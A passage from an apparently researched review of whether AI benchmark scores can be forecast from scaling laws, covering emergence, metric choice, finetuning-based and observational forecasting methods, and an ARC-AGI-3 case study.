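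This is good evidence for Epoch AI's premise in its narrow form. On all twelve benchmarks, models that had begun to improve kept improving, and a curve with only two constants predicted how much. But the study used popular benchmarks, which are likely to be ones where models of ordinary size make visible progress.

They also compared the direct formula with a more flexible one that allows a bend in the curve. The flexible formula missed by 2.5 points on average, but each formula did better on six of the twelve benchmarks. A forecaster without the large model's score would have had no obvious way to choose between them.

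Two-step methods did worse on the same models, with average misses of 4.4 and 4.7 points depending on how they converted loss into accuracy. The direct formula's average miss in this comparison was 1.5 points, not 2.0. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to compounding errors, because a small error in predicted loss produces a large error in predicted accuracy wherever accuracy changes quickly with loss. Averaged across all benchmarks, the two-step methods also fitted the training runs slightly worse, which doesn't support the researchers' claim that these methods often fitted better but still predicted worse. Some of the gap may come from curves that matched the data poorly.

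Other versions of the direct formula did about as well. One replaces compute with separate terms for parameters and training text:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. It missed by 1.8 points on runs that were either larger than those in the fit or had an unusually large amount of text per parameter. Another predicts the chance that a model solves a programming problem at least once in k attempts. On HumanEval, it missed by 2.8 points on larger runs and higher values of k. This is a simple form of inference compute, so the result hints that gains from extra attempts are regular too, but repeated attempts are a long way from the trained reasoning of current systems.

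The main limitation is that most of these experiments extrapolate over only a small increase in compute. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so a factor of 6.7 covers little more than a year of growth, and Gadre and colleagues' factor of 20 covers about two years. Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 covers a factor of about 1,000, and only OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4 extrapolated that far. Krajewski and colleagues' largest run also used less than 1/10,000 of the compute estimated for Grok 4.

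In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show why accurate extrapolation over a short distance doesn't guarantee accuracy over a long one. They fitted a scaling law for loss to separate samples of 128 small runs. The fitted laws' predictions agreed well near the data but diverged further out, where they depend mostly on the loss floor E. Small models provide little information about E because their loss is still far above it.

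The same study shows that a fixed recipe can give misleading results if researchers tune it badly. Small models are much more sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within a narrow margin of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When the researchers tried only 4 settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Poor tuning of the smallest models may therefore explain some apparently irregular scaling.

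### Tasks that don't follow the curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reaches a much less favourable result from some of the same data. Gadre and colleagues had tested their models on 46 tasks before narrowing the list to 17. Lourie, Hu and Cho examined all 46 and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). They sorted the other 28 into five types, which have quite different consequences for Epoch AI's premise.

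| Type | What happens to scores as loss falls | Consequence for the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | They get worse | Counts against it if models had been above chance |
| Nonmonotonic | They change direction | Counts against it if a rise turns into a fall |
| Noisy | They improve, but very unevenly | Leaves the direction intact but makes forecasts imprecise |
| Trendless | They show no clear direction | None if models are still at chance |
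| Breakthrough | They stay low and then rise sharply | Compatible with it once the rise has begun |

Epoch AI's premise applies to tasks on which progress has started. A trendless task may be too hard for models with at most 6.9 billion parameters. Scores on a breakthrough task rise without warning but may be easy to extrapolate afterwards. Inverse and nonmonotonic tasks are a more serious problem for Epoch AI, especially when scores first improve and then decline, because the premise is that such a decline is unlikely.

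The 39% figure also depends on a strict definition of "predictable". Lourie, Hu and Cho require a straight line after a transformation:

f(y) = a·g(x) + b

Here y is the task score, x is the validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training), f and g are fixed transformations, and a and b are constants. A task goes in the breakthrough group when an S-curve describes its scores better than this line does. Epoch AI routinely fits S-curves, so its method could handle some of the tasks that count as failures here. But the classification is based on the shape of the whole curve, not the accuracy of forecasts, so a task could pass and still be hard to predict from its first few scores.

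The 39% figure is a good reason not to assume that a new task will behave like the twelve in Krajewski and colleagues' study. The tasks that didn't follow the expected pattern came from well-known collections, and nobody had chosen them to make scaling look unpredictable. But 39% isn't an estimate of how often Epoch AI's premise is true.

Some of the irregularity may come from how researchers run a test. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of DataDecide, another set of controlled training runs, on tasks both had used. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but improved smoothly in DataDecide's. The two projects used different architectures, prompts and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend appeared among Gadre and colleagues' more varied models but not among the DataDecide models,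 whose losses covered too narrow a range to show it.

This weakens the evidence from nonmonotonic tasks, since a decline that disappears under another test format may not be a decline in ability. But a forecaster still has to predict scores in whatever format the benchmark uses. Lourie, Hu and Cho add that a better formula can't solve the problem. If a score rises under one set of conditions and falls under another, no curve fitted under the first set will predict the fall under the second.

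The choice of validation text can also change which training data look better. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama follow the same curve when the researchers measure loss on C4. When they measure it on programming code instead, the C4 models appear to do much better at any given loss, probably because RedPajama contains more code, which lowers a model's loss on code without making it better at HellaSwag. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 to code reverses which training data look better. This mainly affects comparisons between recipes. With a single recipe, a different validation text changes the spacing between the models' losses but usually leaves the models in the same order.

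If no simple formula suits every task, a model can learn the curves from examples. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicts the scores over the remaining 80%. Its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for S-curves that convert loss into accuracy, even though only the S-curves used the true later loss.

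The network follows a single model through training, and going from 20% to 100% of a run is only a fivefold increase in compute, so this doesn't test whether small models can predict large ones. But the result does suggest that many tasks whose scores look irregular when fitted with a simple formula still have patterns in them. A version of the network given only past task scores, without loss, beat the S-curves on nine of the ten tasks or groups of tasks that the paper lists separately. Partway through training, a model's earlier scores on a task seem to predict its later scores better than its average loss does.

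Some tasks remained hard to predict. On BoolQ, the network's predictions were off by 5.3 points, not much better than the 7.0 points from always guessing the average score in the training data. Someone forecasting frontier models also has no equivalent of those 144 runs, because developers train only a few models at the largest scale and rarely publish scores from the middle of training.

### Whether equal loss means equal ability

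The two-step method assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested a version of this assumption with more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They changed one part of the recipe at a time and looked at the relationship between loss on general text and loss on a task. A shifted power law described it well:

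L_task = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

The two E terms are the lowest losses the recipe can reach on the text and on the task, and K and κ are constants.

Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicate documents from one collection, The Pile, shifted it slightly. Model size, context length and optimiser settings made little or no difference, and changing the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, usually had only a small effect. More surprisingly, switching from Llama, a Transformer, to Mamba, which has a quite different architecture, also made little or no difference. Two models that learn from the same data and reach the same training loss should therefore have closely matched losses on the tasks too.

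However, task loss measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, whereas accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends on whether that answer gets more probability than each alternative. Suppose one model gives the correct choice 30% and the three wrong ones 40%, 20% and 10%, so it gets the question wrong. Another also gives the correct choice 30%, but gives the wrong ones 25%, 25% and 20%, so it gets the question right. Both models have the same loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) identifies this as a main reason why accuracy is harder to predict than loss, because a forecaster also needs to know how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change.

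In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results, Mamba models never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, yet their loss on the correct answers fell along the same kind of curve as on other tasks. The models were making measurable progress that their benchmark scores didn't reflect.

Lourie and colleagues also tested whether the assumption holds for accuracy. They compared Transformers with two different placements of the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a stable range. With the training data held fixed, models with equal loss had similar accuracy whichever placement they used. But the test covered only a few easy tasks and models with at most 134 million parameters, because harder tasks give no useful signal at that size. It therefore doesn't establish that equal loss would mean equal accuracy on a benchmark like GPQA.

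When models differ in their data and later training, loss is a poor guide to their benchmark results. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text and compared the ranking with their results on six hard benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was 0.81 when the models were ranked by measures of how well they predicted the steps of expert solutions. In a separate test, measures of this kind roughly halved the error when forecasting accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute. Loss can therefore still help forecasters, provided it is measured on text that resembles the task.

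The training data can determine whether a task shows any progress. When Krajewski and colleagues replaced their mixture of web text, code and mathematics with C4 alone, scores on eight of the twelve benchmarks still rose more than 10 points above chance, and the direct formula fitted those scores well. But on code and mathematics, the models stayed at chance up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. With the original mixture, the same architecture had improved smoothly on those benchmarks over the same range of compute.

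Frontier developers change their data with every generation and add instruction tuning and reasoning training, which none of these scaling laws cover. Experiments that hold the recipe fixed therefore can't test Epoch AI's assumption that such improvements will continue at the same pace.

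## Tasks on which models still score at chance

Epoch AI's premise covers tasks on which models have already begun to improve. For abilities that models don't have yet, a forecaster first needs to know when improvement will begin. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a score at chance gives very little information about when that will happen. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how sudden the start of progress is, and a few have tried to predict it.

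### Emergence and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Scores stay near chance up to a certain scale, then rise well above chance. One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much compute to show a similar improvement.

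When scores stay at chance as models grow, people can wrongly conclude that further scaling won't help. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, neither GPT-3 nor the later model Chinchilla beat chance, even at about 5 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP without the architectural changes they had suggested.

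These examples don't prove that the abilities appeared suddenly. The next smaller PaLM model used roughly a tenth of the compute, and in the earlier worked example a tenfold increase took a model from 40% to 55% on a smooth curve. The threshold can also move. Wei and colleagues expect better training data to lower it, and LLaMA-13B later beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring rule produces many of the jumps. Their central claim, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), is that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics make abilities look emergent, while linear or continuous ones show smooth and predictable improvement. For example, if a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right, and its chance of getting each one right is independent of the others, its accuracy on the full answer is the per-token accuracy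 raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the full answer |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The first improvement raises per-token accuracy by 30 percentage points but the score by only 11. The second raises per-token accuracy by 15 points and the score by 49. The weakest of these models would have an 82% chance of scoring zero on a 200-question test, so the score would probably not show its progress up to that point. A forecaster who tracked per-token accuracy could see that progress and calculate when the score would start to rise quickly.

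According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replotted published results with continuous metrics and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some jumps could be genuine. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites their finding that 8% of the BIG-Bench datasets with the sharpest breakthroughs remained emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of such jumps as contested.

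Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. They still thought the explanation incomplete, partly because many emergent tasks are simple classifications, with no long answer to get partly right. They also pointed out that the smoother curve didn't show at what scale the score would begin to rise. This second objection matters more for forecasting, because a smooth metric helps only if forecasters can reliably convert it into the score, as they can in the ten-token example.

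### Why the conversion fails on multiple-choice tests

Schaeffer and Koyejo later worked with other colleagues on *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, which shows how hard this conversion is for multiple-choice tests. As in the earlier example of two models with equal loss, the result depends on how much probability each wrong option receives. The researchers used five model families and twelve benchmarks to find out where predictability disappears. Scoring a question takes three steps:

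1. The model gives the correct option a probability, out of everything it could write next.
2. The tester keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
3. The model gets the question right if the correct option has the highest probability.

On ARC-Challenge, the correlation between training compute and a question's result was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions after the first step, but for only about 40% after the second. The third step weakened the correlation further.

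Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because shifts in probability between wrong options don't cancel out. They matter only where a wrong option is close in probability to the correct one, so a forecaster needs to know which options those are on each question. The Brier score, a continuous measure of the error in a model's probabilities, didn't restore predictability either, because it also depends on the wrong options.

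Researchers have suggested forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. The probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, which gives forecasters some regularity to use. But for the same probability on the correct option, the probability on wrong options can differ by several orders of magnitude.

Loss can improve while a model is still guessing, perhaps because the probabilities it assigns to the right and wrong answers rise together. A small model might learn that the answer should be one of four letters before it learns which letter is right. Its loss on the correct letter would fall smoothly, but this would be little help in predicting when the model will be able to answer the questions.

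### Sampling many answers

For tasks with open answers, researchers can measure success rates that an ordinary test would record as zero. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this by having a model answer the same question repeatedly until a set number of answers, r, pass a check. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. The paper sets r to 1 or 2 and stops after about 100,000 attempts, so it can detect success rates as low as about 0.001%.

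They also derive a formula for how the success rate should grow. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its loss is the sum of their losses. If each token's loss falls towards zero as the same power of model size N, then

success rate = exp(−c·N^(−α))

where c and α are constants. This has the same form as the direct formula that Krajewski and colleagues used for benchmark scores, with model size in place of compute.

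Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the smaller models to predict the success rate of the largest one. Their most detailed method fits each question separately, partly using the loss on correct answers.

| Task | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 5.99% |
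| HumanEval, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.31% | 0.26% |

At the lower two rates, a test with one attempt at each of 200 questions would most likely record no correct answers or just one. Hu and colleagues can therefore detect progress that doesn't show up in standard scores. But they forecast only as far as their largest model, which had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next one down and, because training text grew in proportion, about 2.6 times the compute. That model was still bad at all three tasks, so the experiment didn't test whether the formula could predict a rise to high scores.

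The formula failed on a set of eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples. On five of them, success rose faster than the formula predicts. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues prove that multi-step reasoning, a common explanation for sudden gains, should have the opposite effect here. If each step follows the formula, success on the whole chain grows more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits it.

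The researchers suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a stronger one takes over as models grow. A curve based on two mechanisms fits the data better, but it has more constants to adjust, and the researchers call their validation superficial. If they are right, results from small models reflect only how the weaker mechanism improves, and a forecast based on them will be too low.

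Sampling many attempts doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses will soon pick the right answer by luck. It also becomes expensive when each attempt is long. A thousand attempts at a task that takes an AI agent several hours could cost more than the forecast is worth.

### Finetuning small models on the task

Another method is to finetune weak models, which means training them further on the task itself, and measure how much sooner they start to improve. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that a finetuned model rises above chance at a higher pretraining loss than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt. With more finetuning data, even weaker models rise above chance. By measuring this shift at several amounts of data, researchers can estimate the pretraining loss at which a model would succeed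 without finetuning.

They describe accuracy with a line that is flat until a threshold and rises after it:

accuracy = B + A·max(E − L, 0)

Here L is pretraining loss, B is the score before improvement begins, A is the speed of improvement, and E is the loss at which it begins. A second formula describes how E changes with the amount of finetuning data D:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from the finetuned models. Setting D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the forecast for a model without finetuning.

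Snell and colleagues fitted these formulas to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model from the OpenLLaMA series, nearly all of which still scored close to chance. They then used copies of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find where improvement actually began. On all four benchmarks, the predicted point was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the actual one. The researchers then removed the more advanced copies to test how far ahead the method could predict. The last column of the table converts their results into time, assuming that compute grows four- to fivefold a year.

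| Benchmark | Furthest successful forecast, in compute | Equivalent growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 11 to 13 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 10 to 12 months |
| CoLA, on grammatical sentences | 2.3 times | 6 to 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 5 to 6 months |

This is the best direct evidence that researchers can predict when progress on a standard benchmark will start. A year's warning would be useful to a developer or a regulator but is far too short for a forecast of 2030. Snell and colleagues contrast this result with OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation on a task where smaller models had already begun to improve.

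The margin of 0.1 nats also allows large errors in model size. Snell and colleagues applied their method to APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which every Llama 2 model scored below 0.2%. They predicted that improvement would begin 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, which they converted to a model size of about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). On that conversion, 0.1 nats corresponds to a factor of about 2.8 in model size, so a forecast could be wrong by that much and still count as successful. Nobody has trained the larger Llama 2 model needed to check the APPS prediction.

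The method also needs training examples for the task. MMLU has no proper training set, so the researchers finetuned on the test questions and measured accuracy on a separate validation set. There are far fewer examples to finetune on when a benchmark keeps its questions private or when nobody has turned an ability into a dataset. Snell and colleagues say finetuning may also work less well when a task combines many skills, as agents' tasks often do. They don't know whether finetuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there.

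### Thresholds in pretraining loss

On some tasks, scores seem to begin improving at a particular pretraining loss, whatever the model's size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of up to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Scores improved steadily from the start on eight of twelve tasks. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese version of GSM8K and the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2.

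The same threshold appeared in the probability of the correct choice, which stayed flat on MMLU and C-Eval until loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but before the threshold it was no better than that of a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25%, which is (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The models had apparently become less confident in their guesses without learning more about the answers, so the early improvement does not seem to be the hidden progress that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo described. Snell and colleagues also found that improvement on MMLU and CommonsenseQA starts abruptly with a probability-based metric.

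*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in much smaller models trained to predict sequences. Abilities appeared at nearly the same loss in models of different sizes, although the smallest model began to improve slightly earlier on one ability.

Because loss is predictable, a developer who knows the threshold can estimate how much compute a new model will need to reach it. But the threshold is hard to learn in advance. Du and colleagues found theirs by training models past it. Their 28 smaller models, trained on up to 500 billion tokens each, all stayed close to chance on the four tasks, with no sign that improvement would start at a loss of 2.2. That threshold also doesn't apply to other projects, since loss depends on the training text and how the tokenizer divides it. Du and colleagues add that there is no guarantee of further thresholds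 at larger scales. Their method can help predict when a model will gain an ability that a similar model already has, but not when the first model will gain it.

### Jumps that depend on chance

Even with the right threshold, a forecast might fail because two training runs at the same scale can turn out differently. Zhao and colleagues trained many models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines random parts of training such as the model's starting values. In one experiment, they trained 200 small Transformers at each scale to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

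At many scales, the models fell into two groups, one that had mostly learned to add longer numbers and one that hadn't. As scale increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common score jumped once successful models outnumbered the rest. A researcher who trained one model at each scale would see a sudden breakthrough or steady improvement depending on the random seeds.

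The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss of the worst token in each answer. Some abrupt change was real, because no model succeeded with fewer than three layers, or with fewer than two attention heads per layer. But the scale at which most models succeeded was well above this minimum, so the visible jump was a poor guide to the smallest model that could learn the task.

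They found something similar on MMLU with the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an existing language model. They made 80 copies, reset part of each to random values, and trained them further on news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the text, some copies scored near 0% and others scored 25% (chance) or more. The two groups were also visible in the loss. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, every copy scored around chance or better. But the low-scoring copies of the smaller model had failed to produce answers in the required format, so the jump from near 0% to chance mostly reflects learning that format.

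Suppose a developer trains models at four scales, each with ten times the compute of the last, and their chances of learning a task are 10%, 40%, 70% and 95%. The first success is about equally likely to come at the second scale (36%) or the third (38%). Luck alone can therefore change the scale at which the ability seems to begin by a factor of ten, or about a year and a half of growth in training compute.

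Forecasts of the best available model may be less affected, since only one developer has to succeed. If five independent runs each have a 20% chance of success, there is a 67% chance that at least one will work. Developers use similar methods and data, so their results probably aren't independent. Training large models repeatedly costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues had to use toy models and partly reset models. It is therefore unclear how often frontier models depend on luck in this way.

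### Erdil's objection and the brain as a guide

Forecasters who can't predict when progress will begin may leave new abilities out. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an article for Epoch AI's newsletter, Erdil (2025) argues that this makes forecasts much too low. He accepts that extrapolation often works better for tasks that AI can already do with some minimal competence. But he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't yet do, which an extrapolation of current abilities misses.

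He supports this with several past predictions. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could spell out in rules. Later writers described AI as a technology for making predictions, just before models that generate text and images became prominent. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do included neither programming nor mathematics.

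These examples show that people often underestimate the range of tasks AI will learn, but none of the examples involved extending a benchmark score along an S-curve. They are better evidence against assuming that future AI will have only today's abilities than against Epoch AI's method. Epoch AI also calls its forecast a minimum, which leaves room for abilities that haven't appeared yet. Erdil's objection applies fully only when someone treats that minimum as the whole forecast.

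As an alternative, Erdil starts from the human brain, which shows that a physical system can do everything people do. He lists resources that should be enough for a neural network to match it:

- about 10^15 operations per second while running;
- about 10^24 FLOP for training, because a person lives for about a billion seconds by the age of 30;
- as much training data as a person encounters while growing up;
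- a learning algorithm smaller than 100 megabytes, about the limit set by the human genome, which takes less than 10^45 FLOP to discover.

Erdil thinks AI developers already have the computing power and, for most tasks, the data for human-level AI, but lack the algorithm. Physics limits the useful computation evolution could have done to 10^45 FLOP. He assumes that the compute needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between what developers have used so far and that limit. He estimates that they have used 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP and expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. Starting from 10^30, that covers three of the fifteen remaining factors of ten, so the chance of finding the algorithm is 3/15, or 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He expects the real probability to be significantly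 higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

The result depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can check. Starting from 10^26 FLOP changes it little, giving 3/19, or 16%. But the upper limit isn't an estimate of what the search requires, and if the right limit were 10^36, the first calculation would give 50%. Treating each factor of ten as equally likely is a choice made out of ignorance about algorithms. Developers also use much of their compute to run known algorithms at larger scale, so their total compute is a doubtful measure of how much searching they have done. Researchers, unlike evolution, can choose what to try next, so they may need much less computation.

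The calculation also gives one probability for human-level AI in general, whereas a benchmark forecaster needs dates for particular tasks. Erdil does predict the order of tasks. He argues that AI should reach human level first where it has a large advantage in data and where evolution has had little time to give people efficient algorithms. On this reasoning, scientific work should come before perception and physical movement. This helps forecasters judge which flat scores might rise soon, which a list of current scores doesn't, but it doesn't predict when they will rise.

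### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments, rose quickly from near zero. The ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that people can solve every environment, and its April revision lists 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, as the best score by a frontier model at release. The foundation later reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026).

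A forecaster in March had only one usable frontier score, which isn't enough to estimate a slope. The earlier version of the paper gave the best score as 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but the difference between two versions of the paper doesn't measure the speed of progress. The forecaster could instead have derived a slope from the earlier worked example, which, combined with the estimated growth in compute and algorithms, gives a rise of about 1.13 in log-odds a year. The table treats chance on ARC-AGI-3 as zero and compares this forecast with one that a second forecaster could have made on 24 July by drawing an S-curve through the March and July scores.

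| Date | Actual score | Forecast made in March | Forecast made on 24 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 30.16% | 0.7% | – |
| 3 September | 62.7% | 0.8% | 60% to 68% |

The range in the last column depends on which day in March the second forecaster counts from. The March forecast would have put a score of 30% about four years away, but it was about four months away. Even a slope five times as steep would have predicted only about 6% for September.

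By contrast, the July forecast would have been close to the actual result. This fits Epoch AI's premise very well, since the start of progress was hard to predict but progress then followed an ordinary S-curve. But this is a single case, and an S-curve can pass through any two rising scores, so only the September score tests the curve. The two later scores also came from different developers' models and were only six weeks apart.

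Other methods would have helped only a little in March. Repeated attempts might have revealed small differences between models, but outsiders couldn't finetune on a private test set, and no similar model had yet passed a loss threshold that could serve as a guide. People can solve the environments, and AI developers already had more training compute than Erdil attributes to a human lifetime. His approach would therefore have given a good reason not to treat 0.50% as a sign that the goal was distant, but it wouldn't have predicted a score of 30% by July.

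The September results also show that a score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages the information it receives. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and the foundation treats it as the like-for-like figure. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. The 37-point difference reflects the setup, not progress over time, so plotting the 99.9% after the July score would greatly overstate the speed of improvement. A forecast for a benchmark like this one has to specify the harness as well as the date.

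## Comparisons across many published models

The controlled experiments kept the recipe fixed but stopped far below frontier scale. Observational studies reach that scale by using models that other people have released, though these models differ in almost everything at once. Researchers collect the models' benchmark scores and relate them to training compute or to scores on other benchmarks. Owen's 2024 paper, the main evidence for Epoch AI's premise, is an observational study.

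The correlation between compute and scores doesn't show how much one developer would gain by using ten times as much compute, because developers with more compute often have better training data and more researchers, and models with more compute are usually newer. In the earlier example of models from different years, the fitted slope was almost twice the true one. As in that example, the correlation is still useful for forecasting as long as compute and algorithms keep improving in step.

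### What compute explains on GPQA

Across many models with different architectures, data and training methods, Epoch AI reports an R² of 0.45 between training compute and GPQA scores, so a line fitted to compute accounts for 45% of the variation in scores. The typical error is still 74% (√0.55) as large as it would be from predicting the average score for every model. Compute is clearly related to GPQA performance, but it predicts individual models' scores poorly. Forecasts of the frontier may be more accurate because they exclude the many models that score poorly for their compute.

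The report's check on GPT-4.5 uses the same kind of comparison. GPT-4.5's gains over GPT-4o on GPQA and on a set of hard mathematics problems would both be on trend if it used roughly 25 times as much compute as GPT-4o. The two benchmarks imply similar compute ratios, which is mildly reassuring. But if the GPQA scores come from the 198 Diamond questions, the difference between the two models' scores has a standard error of up to 5 points. At the usual 14 points per tenfold increase in compute, the 20-point gain is then consistent, within one standard error, with any compute ratio from about 12 to 60. The check could therefore easily have missed a moderate slowdown, though it would have detected a complete failure of scaling.

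### One set of abilities for many model families

Part of the scatter on GPQA comes from assuming that a unit of compute is equally useful to every developer. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto drop that assumption in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They propose that a few underlying abilities determine a model's scores on all benchmarks, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. A family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

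Their model has three parts. Written for scores instead of error rates, they are:

S = θ·log(C) + ν

B = γ·S

logit(p) = β·S + α

S is a short list of numbers that describes a model's abilities, and C is its training compute. Each model family has its own constants, θ and ν, which describe its efficiency. B is the score on an ordinary benchmark, which the researchers use to estimate S. The last line is an S-curve that converts abilities into p, the score on the task they want to predict. Its constants, β and α, are the same for every family.

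As an example with a single ability, suppose that S rises by 1 for every tenfold increase in compute in two families, but is always 0.5 higher in family B than in family A at the same compute. Family B then reaches any given level of S with about a third as much compute (10^−0.5). Scores plotted against compute form a separate curve for each family, so a single curve fits them badly, but scores plotted against S all fall on the same curve.

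To estimate the abilities, Ruan and colleagues collected results for 77 base models (pretrained but not instruction-tuned) from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for the most variation between models. One combination, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Two more, one weighted towards mathematics and code and the other mainly towards programming, brought the total to about 97%.

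Within each family, the main ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. The R² for GPQA across all models was 0.45, which suggests that differences between families cause much of the scatter. But this comparison makes the method look better than it is, because it compares an average of many benchmarks with a single one, and because the families are so small. They average fewer than four models each, and a straight line fits three or four rising points well almost regardless of their pattern. For example, if three evenly spaced models score 0, 1 and 3, the second gain is twice the first, yet R² is still 0.96.

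The stronger evidence comes from predictions of models left out of the fit. The researchers fitted their curves to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and predicted the other 30 models' scores on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The estimated abilities predicted those scores much better than compute did, and each task followed a smooth S-curve. With so many models, the researchers could see the steep part of a curve that a study of five models might have recorded as a jump.

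However, many of the smaller models had already learned the arithmetic tasks. With the usual cutoff, so many scores were near perfect that the prediction was trivial, so the researchers lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its normal level. These tests show that the start of a rise can be enough to predict the rest, which supports Epoch AI's premise, but they don't show how to predict progress on a task where every model is still guessing.

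Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024, when many of the models the curves would apply to did not yet exist. In September they tested the curves on 20 newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B, and reported that the predictions remained accurate. This is better evidence than an ordinary test on withheld data, because nobody could adjust the curves after seeing the results.

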